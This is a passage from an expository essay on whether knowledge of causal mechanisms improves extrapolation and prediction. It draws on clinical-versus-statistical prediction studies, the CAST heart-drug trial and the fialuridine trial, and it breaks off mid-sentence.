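Pérez-González and Iranzo accept that evidence of mechanisms can help with extrapolation but deny that it is necessary. Suppose researchers know that high blood pressure has different causes in different ethnic groups, and so test a drug separately in each. They chose the groups because of what they knew about mechanisms, but the test results support the conclusion, and they might have chosen the same groups using other background knowledge. Mechanisms can also behave differently in new conditions. The drug isoprenaline, for instance, can raise or lower blood pressure.

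They think such evidence is much better at blocking an extrapolation than at supporting one. A single relevant difference between the study population and the target is enough to block it, but supporting it requires knowing about most of the places where the two might differ and about anything that could mask the effect. Studies of outcomes in the target could reveal masking, but people usually extrapolate because they can't do such studies. This is a strong point against the joint-evidence view, since the two kinds of evidence can't make up for each other's weaknesses where only one is available. For benzo[a]pyrene, IARC had to judge the risk of masking without any human studies of exposure and cancer.

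In practice, though, the contrast between blocking an extrapolation and supporting one seems less sharp. IARC downgraded DEHP because of a real difference between rodents and people, but that difference turned out not to settle whether DEHP could cause cancer in humans. Pérez-González and Iranzo could answer that a difference only removes the justification for extrapolating and doesn't show that the claim is false. Mechanisms can also support an extrapolation when the relevant parts are few and well understood, as with the harbour master's forecast of which week will bring the highest tides.

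Howick and colleagues list four problems with relying on mechanisms: knowledge of them is often incomplete, it may not apply outside the laboratory, mechanisms can behave paradoxically, and showing that the target's mechanism is similar may require already knowing the effect there (the "extrapolator's circle"). Williamson replies that researchers can sometimes show that two mechanisms are similar without knowing all the details, and that trial results may not apply outside the trials either. He sees paradoxical effects as a reason to study both mechanisms and outcomes. He answers the circle by arguing that evidence of similarity may be far too weak to establish the effect in the target by itself.

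The two sides are closer than this suggests. Howick and colleagues agree that knowledge of mechanisms should help reduce the problem of extrapolation once people have dealt with these difficulties, though they think nothing can entirely solve it. Dragulinescu, who had earlier criticized the thesis, came to accept that combining knowledge of mechanisms with population studies should help.

### When a mechanism misleads

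Kincaid (2021), in *Mechanisms, good and bad*, argues that evidence of mechanisms can be essential, useful or harmful, depending on how the causes are arranged. He also argues that requiring such evidence leads to a regress. If researchers can't show that A causes B without finding an intermediate step M, they must also show that A causes M and that M causes B, and each of these claims would need its own intermediate step. They would also still depend on correlations, because experiments on mechanisms rely on them too.

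The harm comes from a common practice in the social sciences. Researchers who want to know whether A causes B often adjust their statistics for other variables, which means comparing only cases in which those variables are the same. Whether this helps depends on what the variable is:

- *A common cause of A and B.* Adjusting for it removes a misleading correlation.
- *A step between A and B.* Adjusting for it hides a real effect. If free bed nets prevent malaria only when people hang them up, a comparison of households with equal numbers of hanging nets will make the free nets look useless.
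- *A common effect of A and B, called a collider.* Adjusting for it creates a false correlation. Suppose two unrelated diseases are the only reasons for admission to a certain hospital. Every patient there who doesn't have one of them must have the other, so each disease will seem to protect against the other.

Williamson's version of the thesis avoids much of the regress, because it requires only that some mechanism exists, and good enough trials can sometimes show this without identifying an intermediate step. He also doesn't treat mechanisms and correlations as separate sources of evidence, so his view allows the same experiment to bear on both. The harmful adjustments seem to result from knowing too little about the mechanism. Someone who knows that free nets work only if people hang them up knows not to adjust for hanging nets. Kincaid agrees that researchers need to know this much about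 the causes, and gives a case in which an intermediate step strengthens the evidence. If A, B and the intermediate step M are all correlated with one another, a confounder would have to explain three correlations instead of one.

Kincaid limits his argument to the social and behavioural sciences, and to whether a cause has its effect in the population studied, though he suspects it also applies to extrapolation. He advises that, in general, evidence of mechanisms matters most when a claim assumes a lot about the mechanism and has little other support. The claim that a source will be as reliable on unchecked questions as on checked ones often fits this description, because it assumes that the source works the same way on both, and the record can't show whether it does.

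## Whether understanding improves prediction: clinical judgment against formulas

If understanding helps people predict, an expert who has studied a case should do better than a formula that only summarises earlier ones. Researchers have tested this since the 1920s, and the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the results in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. About 20 studies existed by then, on questions such as whether prisoners would break parole or how well students would do at college, and in every one the formula was at least as accurate as the experts (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*).

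In *clinical prediction*, a person weighs the information informally and reaches a judgment. In *mechanical prediction*, a fixed rule turns the information into an answer. The rule is *actuarial*, or statistical, if it is based on how often outcomes occurred in past cases. Both methods can use the same information. A rule can include a psychiatrist's rating or a nurse's description of a patient, as long as somebody records it in a usable form.

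So Meehl's comparison is not quite between understanding and a track record. The sum that predicts tides would count as mechanical, although it draws on a great deal of understanding. And the expert's method is usually more opaque than the mechanical one, as London says of doctors' judgment.

The rules can be very simple. In the earliest comparison Grove and Meehl know of, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

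### Psychosis or neurosis

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked when a mathematical model of a clinician predicts better than the clinician. He used data from 861 psychiatric patients who had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that produces 11 scores. Each score measures how closely a patient's answers resemble those of people with a particular disorder. The patients were later diagnosed with either psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, or neurosis, an older term for milder conditions such as anxiety. Goldberg gave the scores to 29 clinical psychologists, who rated each patient on an 11-step scale from one diagnosis to the other.

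The competing formula multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁

There are several ways to choose the weights. Regression finds the ones that best fit the known diagnoses. Researchers can also fit the weights to a psychologist's own ratings, producing a model of that psychologist. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* compares these methods on Goldberg's data and on a study in which 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures. The figures are correlations with the true outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

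| Method | Psychosis or neurosis | Illinois grades |
|---|---|---|
| Average judge | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Model of the average judge | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Random weights in the right direction | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Equal weights | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Regression weights, tested on new cases | 0.46 | 0.57 |

None of the 29 psychologists did better than the regression formula, and only five did better than equal weights. But even the best formula, with a correlation of 0.46, accounted for only about 21% of the variation in the diagnoses, compared with 8% for the average psychologist.

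### The wider evidence

Grove and four colleagues published a meta-analysis in 2000, summarised by Grove and Meehl, of 136 studies that compared clinical and mechanical prediction of health or human behaviour, including medical diagnoses, business failures and football results. The researchers counted a study as a win for one method only if its advantage was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. Mechanical prediction won 64 studies, clinical prediction won 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties.

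The 8 exceptions had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the clinicians often having more information. In most of the 136 studies the clinicians had everything the formula used and more, and in none was it the other way round. Experience and professional training made little or no difference to how the clinicians compared with the formula.

Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result in 2006. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that statistical methods did better in 52% of the 48 predictions they compiled, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two performed comparably in 38%. The statistical methods were 13% more accurate on average.

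In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout turn the finding into a "Golden Rule" that, given the same evidence, statistical rules predict social matters at least as reliably as experts do, and typically more reliably. This supports the record view, since the formulas don't explain why people break parole or become psychotic.

### Why the formulas win

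Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average. Suppose that 30% of the people with a certain set of recorded facts go on to reoffend. A common measure of error, the Brier score, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who predicts 30% for everyone in the group gets

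0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21

and no other single prediction gets a lower score. A judge who says 10% for half of these people and 50% for the other half, for reasons that have nothing to do with who reoffends, is right about the average but scores 0.25. The inconsistency alone makes the judge worse.

Real judges are inconsistent in this way. Goldberg's models used only the psychologists' own weights, applied the same way each time, and 26 of the 29 models predicted better than the psychologist they copied. In his data, however, consistency accounts for only a small part of the formula's advantage. It raised the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.31, and better weights raised it from there to 0.46. With the Illinois grades, however, consistency made most of the difference.

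Recht's argument assumes that the formula includes everything useful the judge knows, which is often false. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors predicted new students' grades. They had each student's aptitude score and high-school record, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. A formula using only the aptitude score and high-school record did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. The counsellors either learned nothing useful from the extra material or lost the benefit by combining it badly. This is a finding about people, and it doesn't follow from the way the predictions were scored.

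Poor feedback may partly explain why clinicians do worse than formulas. Most clinicians seldom find out whether their predictions came true, and Dawes points out that the outcomes they do see can mislead them. A waiter who expects a table to tip badly may serve it less attentively, then take the small tip as proof that he was right. People also remember striking individuals, such as a student with a modest test score who went on to earn a doctorate, better than statistics. But better feedback doesn't seem to be enough. In a 1965 study by Goldberg, judges learned the correct answer immediately after each of 861 cases and still did much worse than a simple formula with equally weighted scores.

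### What the experts contribute

Equal weights do well partly because moderate changes in the weights affect predictions less than one might expect. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8, even though the weights are reversed. Regression weights are also unreliable in small samples. Dawes says they may need 15 or 20 cases for each measure before they beat equal weights on new cases. Equal weights did better in the Illinois study, which had only nine cases for each measure, while regression did much better in Goldberg's, which had 78.

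However, somebody has to choose the measures and know whether a higher value of each one predicts a better or worse outcome. Dawes thinks experts are good at this and bad at combining the results. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then often fatal. They recorded features of each sample and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

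In a similar 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, the psychologist Phyllis Wittman combined 30 items into a scale, using weights based on earlier research. Some of the items were highly interpretive psychiatric judgments. The percentages that Grove and Meehl list imply that her scale put about 81% of all 343 patients in the right outcome category, against 45% for the hospital's psychiatrists. The psychiatrists probably had an unfair advantage, because hospital staff also judged the outcomes.

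Knowing the direction of each factor may be especially useful when a formula is used somewhere new. Grove and Meehl say that if the best weights for two groups of patients differ a lot, equal weights will usually do better in the second group than weights fitted to the first. But this holds only if each factor has the same direction in both groups. In the pneumonia data, a doctor choosing directions from medical knowledge would have counted asthma as a danger. This would have made the formula less accurate on the hospital's records, where asthmatics did well because they received intensive care, but it would have been right for deciding whom to send home.

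### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. A sociologist's formula gives a certain professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is immobilised in a hip cast. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare, but it would be absurd to keep predicting that he will see a film.

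Nobody needs a record of how often professors in hip casts go to the cinema. People know how a cast prevents someone from getting there, so this is a small example of mechanism knowledge correcting a formula. (A supporter of the reduction thesis could still claim it, because Grove and Meehl trace our confidence to universal experience of such injuries.)

Clinicians often defend their own exceptions by comparing them to the broken leg. Grove and Meehl reply that it is an unusually clear case, because the fact is almost certain and so is its effect. Suppose instead that a friend is 70% sure that the professor has quarrelled with the person he usually goes with, and that 40% of people would still go after such a quarrel. The chance that he goes is then

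0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 84% ≈ 53%

and the best guess is still that he will. The friend may well have understood something about the professor's week, but not with enough certainty to reverse the prediction.

They also argue more generally that clinicians aren't usually right when they disagree with a formula. On yes-or-no predictions, clinicians and the formula are equally accurate where they agree, so if clinicians were usually right where they disagree, they would be more accurate overall. The studies show that clinicians aren't more accurate overall.

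Grove and Meehl recognise that clinicians may still be right about broken legs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinician and a formula disagree on 200 cases. In 20 of them the clinician has noticed something like a broken leg, and she is right in 18. In the other 180 she has only weighed the usual facts differently, and she is right in 72. Overall, she is right in 90 cases and the formula in 110. Someone who followed the formula except in the 20 special cases would be right in 126. So overruling the formula could do harm on average and still be worth doing for a good enough reason. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. If research showed that broken-leg exceptions are usually right, they would advise clinicians to make them occasionally, but only with a high threshold for doing so.

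### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied what happens when people are allowed to overrule a formula in their ordinary work. They looked at 15 firms hiring for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms gradually introduced an online test of skills and personality. An algorithm used the answers to rate applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could consider the rating or ignore it.

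These firms struggled to keep staff. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and the first weeks of that time were paid training. Hoffman and colleagues found that workers hired after the test was introduced stayed substantially longer, after allowing for differences between places and periods. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

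The data from after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant with a lower rating over one with a higher rating. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when the managers were choosing from similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those workers should have been better. Hourly output, available for about a quarter of the workers, showed no sign that the managers were accepting shorter service in return for higher productivity.

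The study was observational, and some of the apparent exceptions may not have been real. Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would seem to have overruled the test. They think managers often overruled it because of bias or mistakes, but they don't claim that managers never had better information. We would expect the same overall effect if a few good exceptions were mixed with many bad ones.

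Hoffman and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Kleinberg and others in which algorithms outperformed judges at deciding which arrestees to keep in jail before trial. Such decisions are harder to score, because nobody finds out what the jailed arrestees would have done if released.

Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who did better. But Recht warns that people who defer to formulas too much can lose their expertise. That could make them worse at noticing when a formula no longer applies.

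### Familiar cases and new ones

These studies are strong evidence against trusting an expert's sense of understanding. The psychiatrists and counsellors presumably felt that they understood the people they assessed, but that feeling didn't make their predictions better than a simple sum. Grove and Meehl answer the objection that clinicians aim to understand rather than predict by saying that understanding that doesn't help with prediction doesn't seem to accomplish much.

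But nobody had shown that this understanding was correct. Grove and Meehl say that predicting from a causal theory requires a fairly complete and well-supported theory, access to its variables, and instruments that measure them accurately. They think no social science meets any of these conditions, though they find this kind of prediction more plausible in astronomy or chemistry. The theory of tides meets the conditions quite well, but the counsellors' ideas about students did not, so the counsellors' failure is little evidence about what the harbour master can predict.

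Studies also mostly tested the formulas on cases like those used to build them. Grove and Meehl defend using a formula in a new clinic, arguing that if it was 20% more accurate than clinicians elsewhere, it could lose 10% in the move and still be ahead. This is a good reason to prefer the formula to the local staff, but it doesn't show how accurate the formula will be, or for which patients it will fail. They also accept that a formula needs testing and updating after a major social change, such as a new probation law, if there are good theoretical reasons to expect the change to affect it. They therefore rely on theory to judge when a formula's track record has stopped being a good guide.

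Recht is more worried about populations changing, which he says quickly makes statistical rules less accurate. If outcomes become completely different from past experience, he says, neither the clinician nor the formula can predict them. That seems right for a clinician whose judgment is only an informal summary of past patients, but it is less clear for someone who knows which causes have changed and which have not.

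A fair test of mechanism knowledge would use formulas that have good records and are about to face a known change, such as a formula for a harbour where building work is about to begin. Researchers would randomly assign experts to receive either the formula's past results alone or those results with a well-tested account of why it works. A third group would get a plausible but false account, to check whether any benefit came from knowledge or just from having an explanation. Before the change, each expert would write down which predictions would go wrong, in which direction and by how much. The researchers would then apply these corrections mechanically, so that experts' inconsistency in applying them could not hide the value of what they knew. They would score the corrections on all the new cases, including those where the formula still worked, because scoring only the failures would reward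 an expert who expected the formula to fail every time.

The study would need many separate changes, not just many predictions. With ten thousand tides behind one new breakwater, researchers could measure the prediction error there very precisely, but they would have tested only once whether the experts could foresee what a breakwater does.

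## Whether medical mechanisms predict what treatments do

The counsellors and psychiatrists who did worse than formulas had no well-tested theory of the people they assessed. Medical researchers often understand a heart or a liver much better than that, and they can test a prediction by randomly giving some patients a treatment and others a placebo. Even so, good knowledge of part of a mechanism has sometimes led them to a harmful treatment.

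### Extra heartbeats and sudden death

In the 1980s, about 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within a year, according to NIH's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a registry entry from the US National Institutes of Health. About half of these deaths were sudden, and doctors presumed that the cause was *arrhythmia*, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Many survivors also had extra beats that started in the heart's lower chambers. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, notes that patients with more of these beats were more likely to die, however well their hearts pumped. Several drugs could suppress the beats, so doctors reasoned as follows:

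drug → fewer extra beats → fewer fatal arrhythmias → fewer sudden deaths

By 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, for various heart rhythm problems.

Good evidence supported the first step, but the second was closer to a guess. Earlier trials of such drugs had found no significant benefit, though most were small and hadn't selected patients with frequent extra beats. Beta-blockers, another type of heart drug, did reduce deaths, but their many other effects might explain this. The NIH entry acknowledges that treating extra beats might not have prevented any deaths.

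A pilot study of 500 patients that began in 1982 showed that a full trial was feasible, but it was too small to show whether the drugs affected deaths. It also showed why the trial needed a placebo group. Extra beats became significantly less frequent in patients on placebo too, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010). Within a year, 19% of the placebo patients had a serious problem, such as heart failure, that a doctor could have blamed on a drug.

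The full trial began in June 1987 at 27 centres and enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. Each patient first tried the drugs, and only those whose extra beats a drug suppressed could continue. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had qualified, according to the CAST Investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989). The researchers then randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which. This was the most favourable test of the reasoning, because the drugs had already suppressed extra beats in everyone being compared.

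In April 1989 the trial's monitoring board found, to its surprise, that many more patients were dying on encainide and flecainide than on placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs after patients had taken them for an average of ten months. The table gives the 1989 figures and the final totals reported by NEJM Journal Watch (1991).

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests, 1989 | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
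| All deaths, 1989 | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| All deaths, 1991 | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

On the final figures, there was about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs.

The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, which had not shown a significant excess of deaths. The researchers looked for patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmia, who presumably had more to gain. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they stopped this part early too, in 1991, because too many patients had died of heart problems in their first two weeks on moricizine and there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

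### Which step failed

The drugs did suppress extra beats, so the reasoning must have failed at a later step. The beats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart and not a cause of the deaths. That would explain why suppressing them did no good, but not why the drugs did harm.

Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, searched the trial's data for an explanation. They counted sudden deaths together with non-fatal heart attacks and new or worsening chest pain, assuming that all of these came from *ischaemia*, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. There were 131 such events on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of those on the drugs were fatal, compared with 17 on placebo. The drugs apparently made patients more likely to die from an attack of ischaemia without causing more attacks.

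This has a plausible mechanism. Flecainide slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026), a slower signal in muscle that is short of blood can circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. Experiments on dogs support this. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes studies in which flecainide caused arrhythmias while the heart was acutely short of blood, at about a twentieth of the concentration needed in dogs whose heart attacks had healed. The lower concentration was within the normal range for treating people.

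If this is right, the drugs had a second route to the outcome that didn't pass through the extra beats, so checking the beats could never have revealed it. Steel's shortcut of comparing a late stage of the mechanism has the same weakness. Suppressing the beats might even have saved some lives, but the trial measured only the net effect, so deaths from the second route would have masked the benefit.

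The trial's results were also hard to extrapolate. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, repeats an estimate that drugs of this kind killed more people each year than combat did in the whole Vietnam War. If all 200,000 users had faced the same added risk as the trial's patients, there would have been nearly 10,000 extra deaths in ten months. But Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, found that the US death rate from coronary disease fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, even as sales of the drugs rose and fell. They ruled out 6,000 or more extra deaths a year. This doesn't show that the drugs were safe, because they mostly took sales from older drugs that may also have been dangerous. But many users probably faced less risk than the trial's patients.

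Karakasis and colleagues think doctors later made a similar mistake by avoiding flecainide in almost everyone with structural heart disease. Most of the trial's patients joined within 30 days of a heart attack, and more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. If flecainide is dangerous mainly during ischaemia, it may be safer for people whose disease is stable. Observational studies partly support this. The largest included 3,445 patients on drugs of this class. Those with obstructed arteries did worse than similar patients on another drug, but selected patients without obstructions had no higher death rate. Karakasis and colleagues consider this evidence too weak to change practice and recommend further studies.

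### A drug that looked safe in animals

The heart doctors trusted a mechanism without a record of the outcome that mattered. Researchers testing fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B, had a reassuring record in animals but didn't know that people differed from those animals in an important way.

In 1993 researchers at the National Institutes of Health began giving the antiviral drug fialuridine to 15 patients for a planned six months. For the first eight weeks the side effects were mild and the amount of virus in the patients' blood fell sharply. Then one patient was hospitalized with a failing liver, and the researchers told all the patients to stop taking the drug. Six more became severely ill over the next few weeks anyway. Five of the seven died, and liver transplants probably saved the other two, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical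 Trials* (1995).

The highest dose of fialuridine in the trial was 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* (Xu, Nishimura and colleagues, 2014) reports that animals had taken higher doses without significant abnormalities. Dogs had taken 12 times as much for 90 days, mice 200 times for 90 days, monkeys 100 times for 30 days, and rats 2,000 times for 30 days.

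Some of these studies were too short. All seven patients who became severely ill had taken fialuridine for at least nine weeks, so tests that lasted only 30 days could easily have ended before the harm appeared. Earlier courses in people had lasted about four weeks at most. But duration can't be the whole explanation, because rats later given 2,000 times the human dose for ten weeks tolerated it well.

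The best explanation so far concerns mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy and have their own DNA. Fialuridine resembles a building block of DNA, and cells can put it into mitochondrial DNA by mistake. Most drugs of this type can't easily cross the membrane around a mitochondrion. *Mitochondrial Expression of the Human Equilibrative Nucleoside Transporter 1 (hENT1)* (Lai, Tse and Unadkat, 2004) found that a human transport protein in this membrane makes such drugs more toxic to mitochondria. Rodents don't have the transporter there, according to *An Engineered Protein-Based Building Block (Albumin Methacryloyl)*, so much less of the drug would reach their mitochondrial DNA. Xu and colleagues say only that this difference may be responsible, and the difference doesn't by itself explain why dogs and monkeys seemed unharmed.

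Xu and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that the important difference is in the liver cells. They replaced most of the liver cells in some mice with human ones and gave the mice 1,600 times the highest human dose. By the third day, all of these mice were lethargic and several had jaundice, while ordinary mice took the same dose for two weeks without liver damage. In the mixed livers, only the areas of human cells were abnormal. Signs of damage appeared even at ten times the human dose. A related drug that doesn't harm people's livers didn't harm these mice either. But the researchers already knew what both drugs did in people, so this was not a prediction.

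Earlier human trials had given some warning. When the fatal trial began, researchers knew of eight deaths among people who had taken fialuridine or a closely related drug, according to the full text of the review. Most of these people had already been seriously ill, so the deaths were hard to interpret. The Institute of Medicine later judged that fialuridine had definitely killed one of them, a man who died four months after a 28-day course.

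Correct knowledge of a mechanism made the warnings harder to recognise. When levels of certain liver enzymes in the blood rise, the cause is usually liver damage. But they can also rise when the immune system is clearing hepatitis B, so researchers took the increases in an early fialuridine trial as a sign that the treatment was working.

The Los Angeles Times' *Deaths in Drug Test Called Unavoidable* (1995) reported that the Institute of Medicine's panel had concluded the researchers could not have prevented the deaths. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, disagreed, arguing that officials had misread the animal tests and that a trial in healthy volunteers had already shown liver damage. However, the later results in rats and ordinary mice suggest that much of the animal evidence was itself misleading.

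More tests on ordinary rats would probably not have helped. Tests on human liver cells might have, if they had lasted long enough. In *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells*, one line of human liver cells showed the damage only after two weeks of exposure, and another line did not reproduce it. Someone who knew that the drug slowly depletes mitochondrial DNA would have had a reason to choose a long test and suitable cells, but in 1993 nobody knew enough to do this.

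### Four problems with mechanisms

Howick and colleagues use the heart trial to illustrate the first of their four problems, that knowledge of mechanisms is often mistaken or incomplete. A drug can also activate a mechanism nobody had considered. Thalidomide relieved morning sickness but caused severe birth defects. Sildenafil, developed for chest pain, turned out to cause erections and became Viagra.

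The second problem is that researchers usually discover mechanisms in laboratories, where they exclude anything that might interfere. In the laboratory, the herbal remedy St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids. One would therefore expect it to lower certain steroid levels in people, but a clinical study found no such effect. Howick and colleagues suspect that another mechanism compensated.

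Third, the same treatment can have opposite effects. Epilepsy drugs sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes make depression worse. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that can worsen the condition they are supposed to treat. So even if two patients share a mechanism, it may respond differently in each.

The fourth problem is the extrapolator's circle. Howick and colleagues argue that Steel's aflatoxin example doesn't avoid it, because researchers needed human data at every stage they compared, which made the rats redundant. This argument seems too strong. Researchers can test whether fialuridine damages mitochondria in human liver cells before they know what it does to patients. They would still need animals or people to learn how such damage affects a whole body.

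The first three problems are reasons to ask how good the knowledge of a mechanism is, and they apply to some claims about mechanisms much more than others. Howick and colleagues agree that mechanisms can help, most often by warning against an extrapolation. For example, the drug benoxaprofen succeeded in trials on younger patients but then killed elderly ones. The liver breaks down benoxaprofen, and frail elderly people tend to have weaker livers. Howick and colleagues think doctors should have suspected the danger from these facts.

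They also give an example of a mechanism helping doctors choose a treatment. A blocked artery in the brain causes one kind of stroke and a burst artery causes another. Aspirin helps patients after the first kind but may harm them after the second. A brain scan shows which kind a patient has had, so doctors can apply the right trial results.

### When mechanistic reasoning counts as evidence

Howick defines mechanistic reasoning as a chain of inference from a treatment, through the relevant mechanisms, to an outcome that matters to patients, such as living longer. A true description of part of the body isn't enough. Howick would accept such reasoning as evidence on two conditions:

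1. People have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome and established how they behave under the treatment.
2. The reasoning explicitly allows for the complexity of these mechanisms and for the fact that they don't always produce the same result.

Howick's example is radiotherapy for large goitres, swellings of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe. Clinical studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks them and is generally safe. A smaller goitre should obstruct the windpipe less, so Howick thinks doctors could have concluded that the treatment would improve breathing, at least in the longer term. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that it did.

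Most of the evidence in this case came from studies of patients. Only the last step was untested, and it depended on the simple mechanics of a partly blocked tube. The prediction was also modest, since it didn't specify how much patients' breathing would improve.

The reasoning behind the heart drugs fails the first condition, and people could have seen this before the trial, because nobody had established how suppressing extra beats with a drug affected the risk of death. It's less clear how anyone could apply the condition to a mechanism they have never heard of. Howick points out that one chart of metabolism comes with 49 explanatory notes, including one about two reactions whose order is still unknown. If the condition requires knowing everything that a swallowed drug might affect, almost no drug will meet it. Howick seems to mean only that the reasoning should have no obvious gaps, but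 fialuridine shows that a serious gap may not be obvious.

A mechanism can mislead even when observational studies seem to support it. Researchers once had a detailed account of how hormone replacement therapy would protect women from heart disease, and large observational studies found that women who took it died less often. A randomised trial later found more deaths from heart disease and stroke among women who took it. The earlier studies had also found that women who didn't take the hormones were more likely to be murdered. The therapy could hardly have prevented murders, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. Howick notes that the treatment might still benefit women in their fifties, though this is disputed. Supporters of the Russo–Williamson thesis could reply that nobody had properly established either the correlation or the mechanism.

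### How often such reasoning succeeds

Critics of mechanistic reasoning have many other examples. For a long time surgeons preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. A mistaken theory also led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants. In a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A for people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who didn't.

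These cases don't show how often such reasoning fails, because people are more likely to remember a treatment that killed patients when doctors expected it to save them than a trial that found goitre patients breathing more easily. Successes can also mislead, since researchers often work out a convincing mechanism only after they know that a drug works.

Drug development provides a less selective sample. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never receive approval for any use, though companies abandon some of them for commercial reasons. About half of the drugs that reach phase III, the large trials that usually come last, fail at that stage. Most of these drugs had a plausible mechanism and some support from laboratory or animal studies, so that combination doesn't make success likely. The mechanisms may still be useful, since drugs chosen without them might have done even worse.

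Minikel and colleagues make a more informative comparison in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024). They asked whether drugs do better when human genetics supports the choice of target, which is usually a protein that the drug acts on. For example, if people born with a less active version of a protein have fewer heart attacks, that is genetic support for a drug that prevents heart attacks by blocking the protein. Minikel and colleagues estimated that drug mechanisms with such support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in clinical development as those without it. Some of the same researchers had estimated in 2015 that the support roughly doubled the success rate. In the newer study, the advantage was greater when researchers could be more confident that they had identified the right gene.

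This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring the value of partial mechanism knowledge. If 10% of drugs without genetic support succeed, a ratio of 2.6 means that 26% of those with it do. The odds rise from one success for every nine failures to about one for every three, as we would expect if genetic support were about three times as likely for a drug that will succeed as for one that will fail.

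Drugs without genetic support usually have some other rationale, so the ratio measures only what this one kind of knowledge adds. Genetic support is evidence that changing the target changes the disease in people, and there was no such evidence for extra heartbeats. Someone who holds the record view could fairly call genetic support evidence about outcomes, since researchers can link a gene to a disease without knowing the steps in between. But they still need to know which protein the gene affects and what the drug does to that protein. Companies may also put more effort into drugs with genetic support, which would make the support look more valuable than it is.

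### Recording predictions in advance

Howick published the two conditions three years after the goitre trial, so the trial's result doesn't test them. To find out how often reasoning that meets the conditions predicts correctly, researchers would have to record its predictions before the results were known.

They could take the next 100 phase III trials to start, so that nobody could pick memorable cases. Reviewers would write down how each treatment is supposed to work, whether the reasoning meets Howick's conditions, and which step is most likely to fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reasoning meets the conditions in 25 trials, of which 20 succeed, and that 30 of the other 75 succeed. Half of all the treatments would then have worked. Someone who predicted a 50% chance every time would have a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who predicted 80% for the first group and 40% for the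 second would score

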